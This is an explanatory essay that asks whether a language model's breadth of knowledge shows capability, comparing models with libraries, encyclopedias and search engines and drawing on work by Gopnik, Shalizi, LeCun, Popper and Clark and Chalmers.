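# Breadth of knowledge without capability: libraries, encyclopedias and search engines as a precedent for language models

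## What libraries, encyclopedias, search engines and language models store and return

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and its developers train it on more writing than any person could read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. People soon notice their range, since the same program will answer a question about Byzantine tax law and then one about tyre pressures. People disagree about whether this is a sign of superhuman ability. Those who doubt it point out that Google, Wikipedia and every large library also hold more than any person knows, yet nobody considers them superhuman minds.

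People disagree about how much a language model's breadth tells us about its capability. *Breadth* is the number and range of subjects on which a person or system can supply correct information. *Capability* is the ability to accomplish tasks, including tasks whose solution nobody has written down yet. To judge how much one tells us about the other, we need some idea of what libraries, encyclopedias, search engines and language models store, and what each returns to a user.

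### The same question put to all four

Suppose a person with kidney disease and a sore knee wants to know which painkiller to take. The general medical answer is fairly settled. Doctors usually prefer paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) to ibuprofen and other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which reduce blood flow to the kidneys and can harm kidneys that already work badly. A doctor would still want to know how advanced the kidney disease is and what other medicines the person takes, and a hot, swollen knee might mean gout or an infection.

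A library catalogue returns titles. Under "kidney diseases" and "analgesics" the person will find textbooks, each with a shelf number. They must still choose a book, find the right page, understand prose written for pharmacists, and apply it to one particular knee. A reference librarian will take a patient to the right shelf but won't help with the later steps. The Library of Congress' *General Information* page lists more than 681,000 reference requests in fiscal 2023, including the use of its research reports by Congress.

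An encyclopedia returns separate articles on kidney disease, ibuprofen and arthritis of the knee. Someone who reads only the article on arthritis may never see the warning about kidneys, so readers have to guess which articles matter and then combine the information in them.

A search engine accepts the question roughly as the person would say it aloud and returns a ranked list of web pages. Many people with kidney disease have sore joints, so a hospital or kidney charity has probably published a page on this that appears near the top. The person still has to decide which page to trust, read it, and check whether it fits their own case.

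A language model returns a few sentences addressed to the person, probably with advice to avoid ibuprofen, a suggestion to take paracetamol within the daily limit, and a question about how advanced the kidney disease is. The person then has much less to do, but still has to decide whether to believe the answer, which is harder than it looks. A wrong answer reads just as smoothly as a right one, and a model working alone supplies no source to check it against.

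### How each one works

A library catalogue has a record for each item, listing its author, title, subject headings and place on the shelf. It holds almost none of the books' content. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) describe this as the logic of the index, in which a record points to a source and stays separate from it. A reader can follow the record back to a book with an author and a publisher.

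An encyclopedia contains knowledge in condensed form, and somebody has decided what to leave out. Qadri and colleagues attribute its authority to editors whose judgements readers can trace and dispute. That description fits a printed encyclopedia with signed entries better than Wikipedia, where most contributors are volunteers and many use pseudonyms, though Wikipedia does keep a public history of every change. In *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center review of the site's statistics, Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report that it received 5.7 edits a second in 2024, nearly 40% of them from approved bots.

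A search engine uses programs called crawlers, which visit public web pages and follow the links on them to find more. From these pages it builds an index, which Google compares to the one in the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page it covers. If the entry for "kidney" lists pages 57, 904 and 12, and the entry for "painkiller" lists pages 57, 310 and 904, a search for both words returns pages 57 and 904. The engine finds them by comparing the two lists, without reading the web again. Finding and returning stored content that matches a request is called *retrieval*.

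Real queries can match millions of pages, so most of the difficulty is in ranking them. Google scores pages on many "signals", such as the keywords on a page and how fresh it is. Notes of a call with one of its engineers, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe the top-level signals as combinations of simpler, raw ones. According to *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), modern engines also convert a short query into keywords that depend on its context, and look for the things it refers to as well as the words. A search for "painkiller" can therefore return a page that only uses the word "analgesic".

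Language models work quite differently. Developers first cut a huge body of text, the *training corpus*, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that really did come next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

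penalty = −ln(p)

Suppose the training text reads "patients with kidney disease should avoid" and the next word is "ibuprofen". A model that gave "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 gets about 0.7. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. To answer a question, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further on people's preferences between answers, which is a large part of why a chatbot replies to a question instead of continuing it.

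Nothing in this procedure files documents away. By the end the weights make "ibuprofen" a likely word after that sentence, but they contain no list of the pages on which the claim appeared. *Parametric memory* is the name for what a language model can recall from its own weights, without looking anything up. (How much text the weights can hold is a question about compression.)

LLMpedia is a research project in which language models write encyclopedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's *Library of Congress (United States)* from its weights alone, and the article gives the size of the collection as over 170 million items. That is still true, but the Library of Congress (2026) now counts more than 181 million. The older figure may have come from one page or from hundreds that repeated each other, and the weights do not record which.

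Researchers disagree about how deeply language models differ from an index. Qadri and colleagues think the loss of sources follows from how the models work, so better interface design cannot remove it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that training compresses patterns into parameters and that nobody can then trace the knowledge to particular sources, but they think the gap is smaller than it looks. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that for many factual relations, a simple linear transformation of a model's internal state can approximate looking up the fact. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that European law should treat ChatGPT partly as a search engine, and for that legal purpose it may be enough that people use both for the same thing. It is not enough for the person with the sore knee, who can open the hospital's page and see who wrote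 it but cannot do the same with a model's weights.

Many people now use a search engine and a language model at once. Current chatbots often call a search engine while they work on an answer, an example of *tool use*. Kerche and colleagues describe how the model rewrites the user's question as several searches, sends them to a search engine run by someone else, and composes one answer from the results. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT did this for 46% of queries. Google's generative AI products use the company's own search engine, according to expert testimony in the US antitrust case against it (Durrett, 2025, *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett*). Google also puts summaries by a language model above its ordinary search results.

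A language model that searches the web gives the user something to check, but Qadri and colleagues argue that this only partly restores the link to sources, because the user still reads the model's reworking of the pages it found. The model also chooses the pages, which the person used to do. Kerche and colleagues tested this on news by sending queries about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models with web search. The models drew on a narrower range of sources. For local users, 41.3% of what the search engines returned was local news, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The results may differ for medical questions, but a ranked list at least shows people the pages they decide not to open.

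### How large the stores are

The Library of Congress in Washington, which calls itself the largest library in the world, has 181 million physical items, most of which are not books. In fiscal 2023, when the total was 178.2 million, it held 25.77 million catalogued books, 78.5 million manuscripts and 15.7 million photographs.

English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, according to Seets and colleagues. Word count is the better measure, since article counts can mislead. The Cebuano edition, written in a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest number of articles but relatively few active users. It owes its size to a bot that writes articles.

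Google states that its index covers hundreds of billions of web pages and takes up over 100 million gigabytes. A more exact figure of about 400 billion documents in 2020 is consistent with this, but the evidence for it is thin. During the antitrust trial, a lawyer suggested that figure to Nayak, who replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe", according to the transcript in The Capitol Forum's *USA v Google* (2023). Lorente and Gardhouse, citing a secondary source, give the 400 billion without his qualification.

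The nearest equivalent for language models is the length of the training corpus. Meta reported training Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and newer models may well have trained on more. The stores also overlap, since developers train language models on Wikipedia among other texts. Wikipedia's 5 billion words, counted once, would be only about 0.04% of a corpus the size of Llama 3's.

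These numbers are easier to grasp when compared with how much a person can read. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year. Over sixty years, that comes to roughly 660 million words, or more than 8,000 books of 80,000 words each. Hardly anyone reads that much. The figures below divide the size of each store by this lifetime total, assuming a length wherever the published figure is not in words.

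| Store | Published size | Assumption | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | over 5 billion words | none needed | about 8 |
| Library of Congress, catalogued books only | 25.77 million books | 80,000 words a book | about 3,100 |
| Llama 3's training corpus | about 15 trillion tokens | 0.75 words a token | about 17,000 |
| Google's index | perhaps 400 billion pages | 500 words a page | about 300,000 |

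The assumptions are rough, especially in the row for Google, but doubling or halving any of them changes the overall comparison little. Seets and colleagues estimate that one person would need about 38 years to read all of English Wikipedia. This agrees with the table, since reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about that long.

The row for Llama 3 measures something different from the others. It counts the 15 trillion tokens the model processed during training, and the model's parametric memory keeps only some of what was in them, whereas the library still has every book it counts and Google can still return a page it has indexed. In that respect the model is more like the human reader, who also forgets most of what they read in those two hours a day. People also learn things they can't get from reading, such as what a sore knee feels like.

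Stores other than language models also hold more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. English Wikipedia, the smallest of the four, holds about eight times that much, yet it cannot perform any task.

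## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

People who doubt that a language model's range is a sign of ability can turn this comparison into an argument with four steps:

1. Libraries and search engines hold more knowledge than any person does.
2. Libraries and search engines have no general capability. They can't accomplish a wide range of tasks.
3. A language model's breadth is of the same kind as theirs.
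4. So a language model's breadth shows no capability.

The sizes of the stores support premise 1, at least if holding text counts as holding knowledge. Premise 2 also seems true, since the Library of Congress has many books on tax law but can't fill in a tax return. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3 and how much follows from it.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from this argument. The weak one is that breadth alone proves nothing about capability. The strong one is that language models are only stores of text, so they have no general capability either.

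The weak conclusion requires only one counterexample. Someone who infers capability from breadth relies on the general rule that anything able to supply correct information on more subjects than any person must be highly capable. A library is a counterexample to that rule, even if premise 3 is false and language models work nothing like libraries.

The strong conclusion needs much more support. Suppose a medical student has memorised a pharmacology textbook. Reciting it wouldn't show that she can treat patients, because the textbook contains the same information and can't treat anyone. But it wouldn't show that she can't treat them either, since she may have learned to do that on the wards or even while memorising. To show that she is no more capable than the book, you would have to show that the information she shares with the book is all she has.

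The strong conclusion about language models therefore depends on premise 3 in full, which means a model would have to resemble a library in everything that matters for accomplishing tasks, not just in the range of facts it can supply. It's easy to defend the weak conclusion and then treat the strong one as established. Even if the weak conclusion is true, breadth could still be some evidence of capability, since evidence can fall well short of proof.

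### Language models as cultural technologies

The best-known case for something like premise 3 comes from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she calls language models "cultural technologies" and lists them alongside writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia. A *cultural technology* is a tool that passes on what other people have already worked out. Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as an individual mind that can be ranked against a clever human.

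She later developed this with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter. They think this person is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's drafts during training, and that the chatbot only connects them.

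Farrell and colleagues endorse premise 3 only in part. They think library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia summarise information, but write that large models "do not merely summarize" it and can also reorganise it. A model can put a simple argument into flowery metaphors or turn ornate prose into plain language, and a catalogue can do neither. They compare this ability to what markets and bureaucracies do. A market price condenses a vast amount of information about what people want and what things cost to make into a number that nobody had written down before the market produced it.

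Shalizi is blunter when he writes alone, in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), where he describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval". He learned to use paper card catalogues as a student, and he thinks worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about those catalogues going feral.

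What makes this form of retrieval new, on his account, is *smoothing*. A smoothed model treats different-looking contexts as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training corpus. The textbook version is a weighted average:

estimated probability of a word = (total weight of the similar contexts that the word followed) ÷ (total weight of all the similar contexts)

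If nobody has ever written "someone with bad kidneys and a sore knee should steer clear of", an exact-phrase search for it returns nothing. A smoother might find three passages that resemble it. Two are about kidney disease, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and "ibuprofen" comes next in both. The third is about runners' knees, with a weight of 0.1, and "hills" comes next. The smoother gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.9 and "hills" 0.1. A language model does something far more complicated, but it too makes similar predictions for contexts it treats as similar.

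Calling smoothing retrieval in the usual narrow sense is a little odd, because smoothing produces an answer when nothing stored matches. Shalizi can reasonably reply that the answer still comes entirely from other people's text. But smoothing is then retrieval only in a broad sense, and premise 3 sounds most convincing when "retrieval" is read narrowly.

By March 2026, in a set of workshop slides titled *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) was calling generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". He says that models produce things they could never have memorised because they have learned *formulas*, such as the standard shape of a scientific paper or a story plot. He takes a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, for whom intelligence belongs to a living person and intellect is the shared stock that intelligent people leave behind. The alphabet, for example, is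 part of intellect, and millions of people learn it who could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks language models give people access to intellect, and concludes that the models are not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence".

The fact that a model learns formulas isn't enough to support his conclusion that it can't solve problems. He says himself that human culture is pretty formulaic, and human scientists who solve hard problems write formulaic papers about them.

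In their most recent joint statement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They describe a language model as a *coarse-graining* of its training corpus, a stripped-down representation that keeps the main patterns and discards most of the detail, much as GDP does for an economy. Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web expresses a similar idea. In Farrell and Shalizi's view, models are no more than this but "also no less", and they find it astonishing that people can now use such representations by typing ordinary sentences.

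One of Farrell and Shalizi's examples is hard to reconcile with the strong conclusion. They expect that a language model could explain, plausibly and in detail, how the Chinese government's economic strategy of "dual circulation" applies to the manufacture of ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever written guidance on the subject. A catalogue can only point to guidance that exists. Farrell and Shalizi add the serious caveat that developers train these models for good average performance, which reduces accuracy in rare or new situations. A model's output may not show that it is in such a situation.

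Shalizi writes in a footnote to the card catalogue post that markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. He isn't sure that cultural traditions do, and if large models do, he has no idea what those feats would be. Someone could therefore agree with Gopnik and her co-authors that a language model is a cultural and social technology, as a market is, and still think it might be very capable.

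### LeCun: retrieval without new solutions

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, comes much closer to the strong conclusion. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he appeared on the Big Technology Podcast in early 2025. The host asked him a question from another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, about why language models, which have memorised much of what humans have written, haven't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would have noticed something.

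LeCun replied that remembering, solving problems that someone else sets, and finding the right questions to ask are three separate skills. He said language models were "really good at retrieval" but not good at finding new solutions to new problems, and even worse at asking questions. He predicted systems that could answer anything a reasonable person might ask, so that using one would feel like having a PhD at your side, though it would really be a system with a gigantic memory.

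He explains his reasons best in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*. He says that solving a new problem requires a search, with one component to propose solutions and another to check them. A pure language model produces one token after another without searching. Developers can add a search by having the model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, but he considers this "very primitive". He also complains that a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid on the long tail of questions that no developer has trained it on.

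LeCun's claim about whether models solve new problems is more useful than most in this debate because it can be tested. Its 2025 form has held up poorly. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. LeCun can reply that this system was no longer a pure language model because it explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, which seems fair as a point about architecture. But people use the systems with the additions, and if a language model plus a primitive search can solve new problems, premise 3 is false of that combination, even if it is true of the model alone.

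### The teapot and the compass

Gopnik tested her view by comparing language models with children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which goes beyond it. They expected language models to be good at imitation and bad at innovation.

In the innovation task, participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool. For example, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The right choice was the teapot, which has nothing to do with geometry but has a round bottom they could trace around. In the imitation task, participants saw the same objects and said which went best with the compass. The expected answer was the ruler, since people tend to keep the two together.

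The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults. Yiu and colleagues then gave the same text to five language models, asking each question six times, once for each order of the three options. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Participant | Imitation: picks the associated object | Innovation: picks the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
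| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Adults clearly beat every model, but the comparison with children is less clear for GPT-4, the best of the five models. GPT-4 trailed children by 9.3 percentage points, and the two published standard errors combine to about 5.3 points, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

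A system that only knew which words go together would pick the ruler nearly every time and score close to zero on innovation, which is roughly what text-davinci-003 did. GPT-4 chose the object that worked about three times in four, which is hard to explain by association alone and doesn't look much like how a catalogue would score. The scores don't show whether GPT-4 relied on web pages about household tricks or on something closer to an understanding of round objects.

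The same team also used the *blicket detector*, a toy machine that lights up when the right blocks go on it. Some versions need one block, and others need two together. Four-year-olds who played with it worked out which blocks were "blickets". The researchers then described the children's observations in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to work out the rule. The children had the advantage of choosing their own experiments.

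These results are old, and newer ones are mixed. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues let later models explore a blicket task for themselves. The models reliably found the rule when one blicket was enough but struggled when two were needed, a bias that adult humans share. Current models can probably answer the teapot question, but it has been on the internet since 2023, so a right answer no longer shows much. Yiu and colleagues had already met this problem when some of their models cited the team's earlier blicket articles.

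Also, since 2024 developers have increasingly trained language models on mathematical and programming problems, where a computer can check each attempt and the model learns from the result. Yiu and colleagues contrast systems that learn from existing text with systems that act, see what happens and correct themselves, and they acknowledge that the second sort come closer to seeking the truth. Training on checked problems differs from a child's experiments with a blicket detector, but it goes beyond imitation, so it weakens premise 3 for newer models.

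### Which premise each reply denies

One can deny premise 1 by saying that a library holds ink on paper and that only its readers know anything. If so, libraries would set no precedent for a model that knows things. Most critics do not dispute premise 1.

Premise 2 is true of a library with nobody in it. A story in Shalizi's card catalogue post shows why it matters that the library is empty. By January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer hadn't arrived. So they wrote its rules and the contents of its memory on index cards and gave one each to Simon's wife, his three children (the youngest was nine) and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on their card whenever another part of the program called on them, and together they proved theorems.

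A box of those cards could not prove anything by itself, but people following the cards could, even though none of them needed to understand the proof. Farrell and Shalizi make a related point about whole societies, saying that markets and bureaucracies let people use their accumulated knowledge together as what the economist Brad DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence". So a defender of the argument has to compare either a library with a model's weights sitting unused on a disk, or a library and its readers with a running model. The first comparison keeps premise 2 true, but we learn little from it about what models do when people use them.

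Premise 3 has received the most careful published reply. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies like books and libraries, with no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. They first defend this view against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before.

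Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism with the example of a very simple program that swaps one name in a sentence for another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it means something because its words and grammar come from people who meant something by them. They call such meaning derivative. They think much of what language models write is both new and derivative, so new text doesn't refute bibliotechnism.

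They then raise a harder problem. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and describe them truthfully under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the reference can't come from the training corpus.

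Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could get its meaning from the workers who gave feedback in training, the model's developers, the person who typed the prompt, or the reader. They think the reader is the most promising, but if readers supply the meaning, it is hard to explain why a sentence that the wind happens to blow into sand means nothing. They say the simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. This argument has force mainly for people who take *interpretationism* seriously, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well. They give only a couple of examples, and say that others would have to test how reliably models can do this.

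A reader can also accept all three premises and reject the step to 4, because breadth might be evidence even if it isn't proof. How much evidence it gives is part of the 2026 dispute over whether AI already has general intelligence.

### Mere retrieval and no agency

Critics of language models often say both that a model only retrieves and that it isn't an agent. One way to tell whether these are one objection or two is to look for things to which only one of them applies.

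A librarian who only retrieves books on request is certainly an agent, since she has beliefs about where the books are and may have desires of her own. A pocket calculator has no desires, but it can multiply two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, producing an answer it had not stored. So there are two objections, and either could be right without the other.

Shalizi's card catalogue post runs together questions of agency and capability. In a single numbered point, he denies that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, then adds that they aren't reasoning or planning systems. Having desires is a matter of agency, while being able to reason to an answer is a matter of capability, and a system can lack the first and still have the second, as a calculator does with arithmetic. His joke about feral card catalogues works because a catalogue has no desires. That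 makes it a fair reply to the fear that language models will develop goals of their own, but it doesn't address the view that they may soon do most office work.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models may have intentions, but that this doesn't imply that human or superhuman intelligence is close. Dogs, for example, have intentions without human-level intelligence.

The word "agent" adds to the confusion, because software companies now use it for a language model that uses tools to work through a long task towards a goal that a person typed in. Farrell and colleagues, however, use it to mean a being that can perceive a changing world and set itself new goals. A model could fall well short of that and still finish the task. In the 2025 podcast, LeCun complained that software agents could only retrieve plans from their training. If he is right, they will fail when a task needs a plan that nobody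 has written down, whether or not they have goals of their own.

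## Stored knowledge and the reader who uses it

The first two premises of the argument from precedent are that libraries hold more knowledge than any person and that they have no general capability. Both describe a library with no readers in it. Libraries rarely matter to anyone when nobody is using them, which raises the questions of whether a library without readers knows anything, and whether the useful things people do with libraries come from the books or the readers.

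### Knowledge that nobody knows

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1968) argues that libraries contain knowledge whether or not anyone reads them. He distinguishes physical objects, states of mind and the contents of thought, which include theories, open problems, arguments and the contents of books. Someone who claims to know that a friend is teasing them is describing a state of mind. But when an examiner certifies that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge, the certificate is about the contents of the thesis, and it stays true if the examiner forgets every word. Popper calls the knowledge in the thesis *objective*, and he thinks such knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it.

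Popper supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned, including how to use the tools. The libraries survive, and people can still learn from them. Popper thinks civilisation might recover after much suffering. In the second, the catastrophe also destroys the libraries, and he thinks recovery would take many millennia.

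People are equally ignorant in both of Popper's cases, so the difference in recovery must come from the books. This is a good argument that libraries contain something that isn't in anyone's head. But people can still learn in both cases. If the libraries survived and nobody could learn from books, recovery would presumably be as slow as if the libraries had burned. The experiments show that libraries make an enormous difference to people who can read, but they give no reason to think that books could rebuild anything by themselves.

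Popper argues that a book can contain objective knowledge even if nobody reads it, anticipating the objection that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it. He gives the example of logarithm tables that a computer calculates to 50 decimal places and prints. Libraries receive copies, but the tables are so cumbersome that nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper still considers each figure objective knowledge. In his view, something is a book because somebody could understand it, even if only a visitor from space who deciphers it after humans have died out.

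The tables make premise 1 easy to accept but less interesting. A computer could print logarithms indefinitely, and every page would add to the stock of objective knowledge, but nobody would think the tables were becoming more able. Popper also counts false theories as objective knowledge, so a library full of mistakes has plenty of it. Breadth is a stricter measure because it counts only correct information. Popper says it is of no interest whether he is entitled to call the unread figures knowledge.

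### The case for a knower

Susan Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, a paper she wrote in 1980, objects that Popper can't leave people out. His own account of how knowledge grows makes her objection easier to see. Popper summarises it as

P1 → TT → EE → P2

where a problem (P1) leads to a tentative theory (TT), criticism and experiment eliminate errors (EE), and a new problem (P2) emerges. Somebody has to make the errors in this scheme, and somebody has to notice them. Haack thinks Popper tries to explain scientists' mistakes, and their ability to build on earlier work, purely in terms of theories and problems, and that the attempt fails.

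She prefers Michael Polanyi's approach, which emphasises personal judgement. When an experiment contradicts a theory, a scientist must decide whether the theory is wrong or the equipment was faulty, and no formal rule can settle the question. Polanyi regarded this as a skill that experienced scientists pass on to apprentices. He still thought that scientific theories describe a world that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so he and Popper agree that what scientists know is objective. They disagree about whether we can fully understand that knowledge without studying how scientists come to have it.

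A medical library may well hold an old textbook that recommends a painkiller, a newer one that warns against it, and the journal article that changed doctors' minds. In Popper's sense, the library contains the whole debate, including the winning argument. But the old textbook is still on the shelf beside the new one, and the reader has to work out which to follow.

Angjelin Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar requirement to language models. For Hila, full knowledge means holding a true belief and having access to good reasons for it. Language models don't meet this standard because they only pass on, fairly reliably, information that other people have already justified. Hila worries that people who rely on them will stop understanding the reasons for what they believe.

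This reasonably describes a chatbot that warns someone with kidney disease against ibuprofen, since doctors justified that advice long ago. It fits less well when a model solves a new competition problem, because there is no published solution to pass on. Hila's standard is also about justification, so a system could fail it and still accomplish many tasks.

People who reject premise 1 because they think knowledge needs a knower would presumably still accept that a reader can get correct information on more subjects from a large library than from any person. The argument from precedent works just as well with that claim.

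### Otto's notebook

One can also hold that knowledge requires a knower and still count some stored text as part of what a person knows. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a mind can include objects outside the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when part of it happens on a screen.

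Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

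Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one, and say the last is arguable. In *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, Ludwig (2014) checks whether a library and Wikipedia on a mobile phone have the same features.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A library | Birth dates on Wikipedia, by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person always has it and usually consults it | Yes | No, it has one location and opening hours | Yes |
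| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| The person trusts it automatically | Yes | Not all of it | Often |
| The person accepted the information earlier, and it is there for that reason | Yes | Mostly no | No |

Even people who accept the extended mind thesis don't count a library as part of anyone's mind. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet probably wouldn't count either, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that now fits many people with phones.

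Ludwig imagines that Otto swaps his notebook for a phone, types "MoMA New York" into Google and reads the address in the results. The fourth condition implies that Otto forgot where the museum was when he switched to a faster method, which seems absurd if the device's function is what matters. But without that condition, a woman who constantly checks Wikipedia on her phone already believes millions of things she has never thought about, such as the birth dates of Moroccan politicians. Ludwig calls this an "explosion of knowledge". He thinks supporters of the extended mind must accept it, and notes that opponents may see it as a reason to reject the idea.

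Ludwig's conclusion has limits that matter for search engines. Darwin's birth date passes the test of easy access because it is in the first sentence of his Wikipedia article. The year Darwin became secretary of the Geological Society is further down, where a reader has to hunt for it, so Ludwig accepts that it fails. The question about kidney disease and a sore knee fails more clearly, because it would be a mistake to type it into a search engine and automatically trust whatever came up. So a search engine may count as part of a person's memory for addresses and birth dates, which require the least work from the reader.

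Other critics think the notebook is only a tool, and that Otto really believes the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, so we don't need to explain Otto's by his beliefs about his notebook. Still others point out that ink marks have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states may have meaning without it. That may be a real difference, but it's hard to see why it should affect whether Otto reaches the museum.

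Assessing capability doesn't require settling this dispute. Clark and Chalmers call a person and an object that work together a *coupled system*, and they say that removing the object lowers the system's competence just as removing part of the brain would. Their opponents would describe the same facts as a man using a tool. On either description, Otto can get to the museum with his notebook but probably not without it, and the notebook has no such ability by itself.

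Harder questions require more of the reader. In *Strange Knowledgeability*, an essay on encyclopedias and AI, Rao says that people need to know more now that they can look everything up, contrary to the common idea that they need to know less. He thinks this because what people already know shapes what they can see. He bases this on experience and doesn't test it, but we can test a similar claim on language models.

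### When the model does the searching

A chatbot that searches the web takes over much of the reader's work. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe the usual arrangement. A program called a *harness* surrounds the model, runs the searches it asks for, and adds the results to the text the model sees. At each step the model either asks for another search or gives its final answer:

text the model sees = instructions + question + its own earlier outputs + all earlier search results

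Suppose someone asks for the name of a museum curator who grew up in a fishing town, wrote a book about clocks and retired to keep bees. Probably no single page mentions all of this. The model has to choose which clue to search for, and clocks are a better choice than bees, since many retired people keep bees. It then has to pick out the curators from the names in the results, look each one up, discard even a promising candidate who grew up in the wrong town, and decide when it has enough evidence to stop. The search index supplies the breadth, including pages published after the model's training ended, and the model does roughly what a person would do with a search engine.

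The division isn't exact, because the harness also does some of the judging. Vuong and colleagues' harness finds 300 promising passages for each query, ranks them again with a second neural network, and normally shows the model one short extract from each of the best ten. They compared it with two other harnesses, using the same three language models and the same document collections, and report that theirs gave more accurate answers every time. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) instead removes the index and lets a model search the files with ordinary command-line tools.

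### BrowseComp

In 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of how well AI systems find hard-to-find information. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, each hard to answer but with a short answer that is easy to check. They confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with web browsing, couldn't solve them.

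OpenAI also had people try the questions without help from AI. They gave up on about 70% of them after two hours of searching, and about one in seven of the answers they did give didn't match OpenAI's. So people with the whole web available got roughly a quarter right, while OpenAI's own Deep Research system got about half. Professional investigators might have done better, but these results show that access to a vast store of information doesn't guarantee that a person will find the answer in it.

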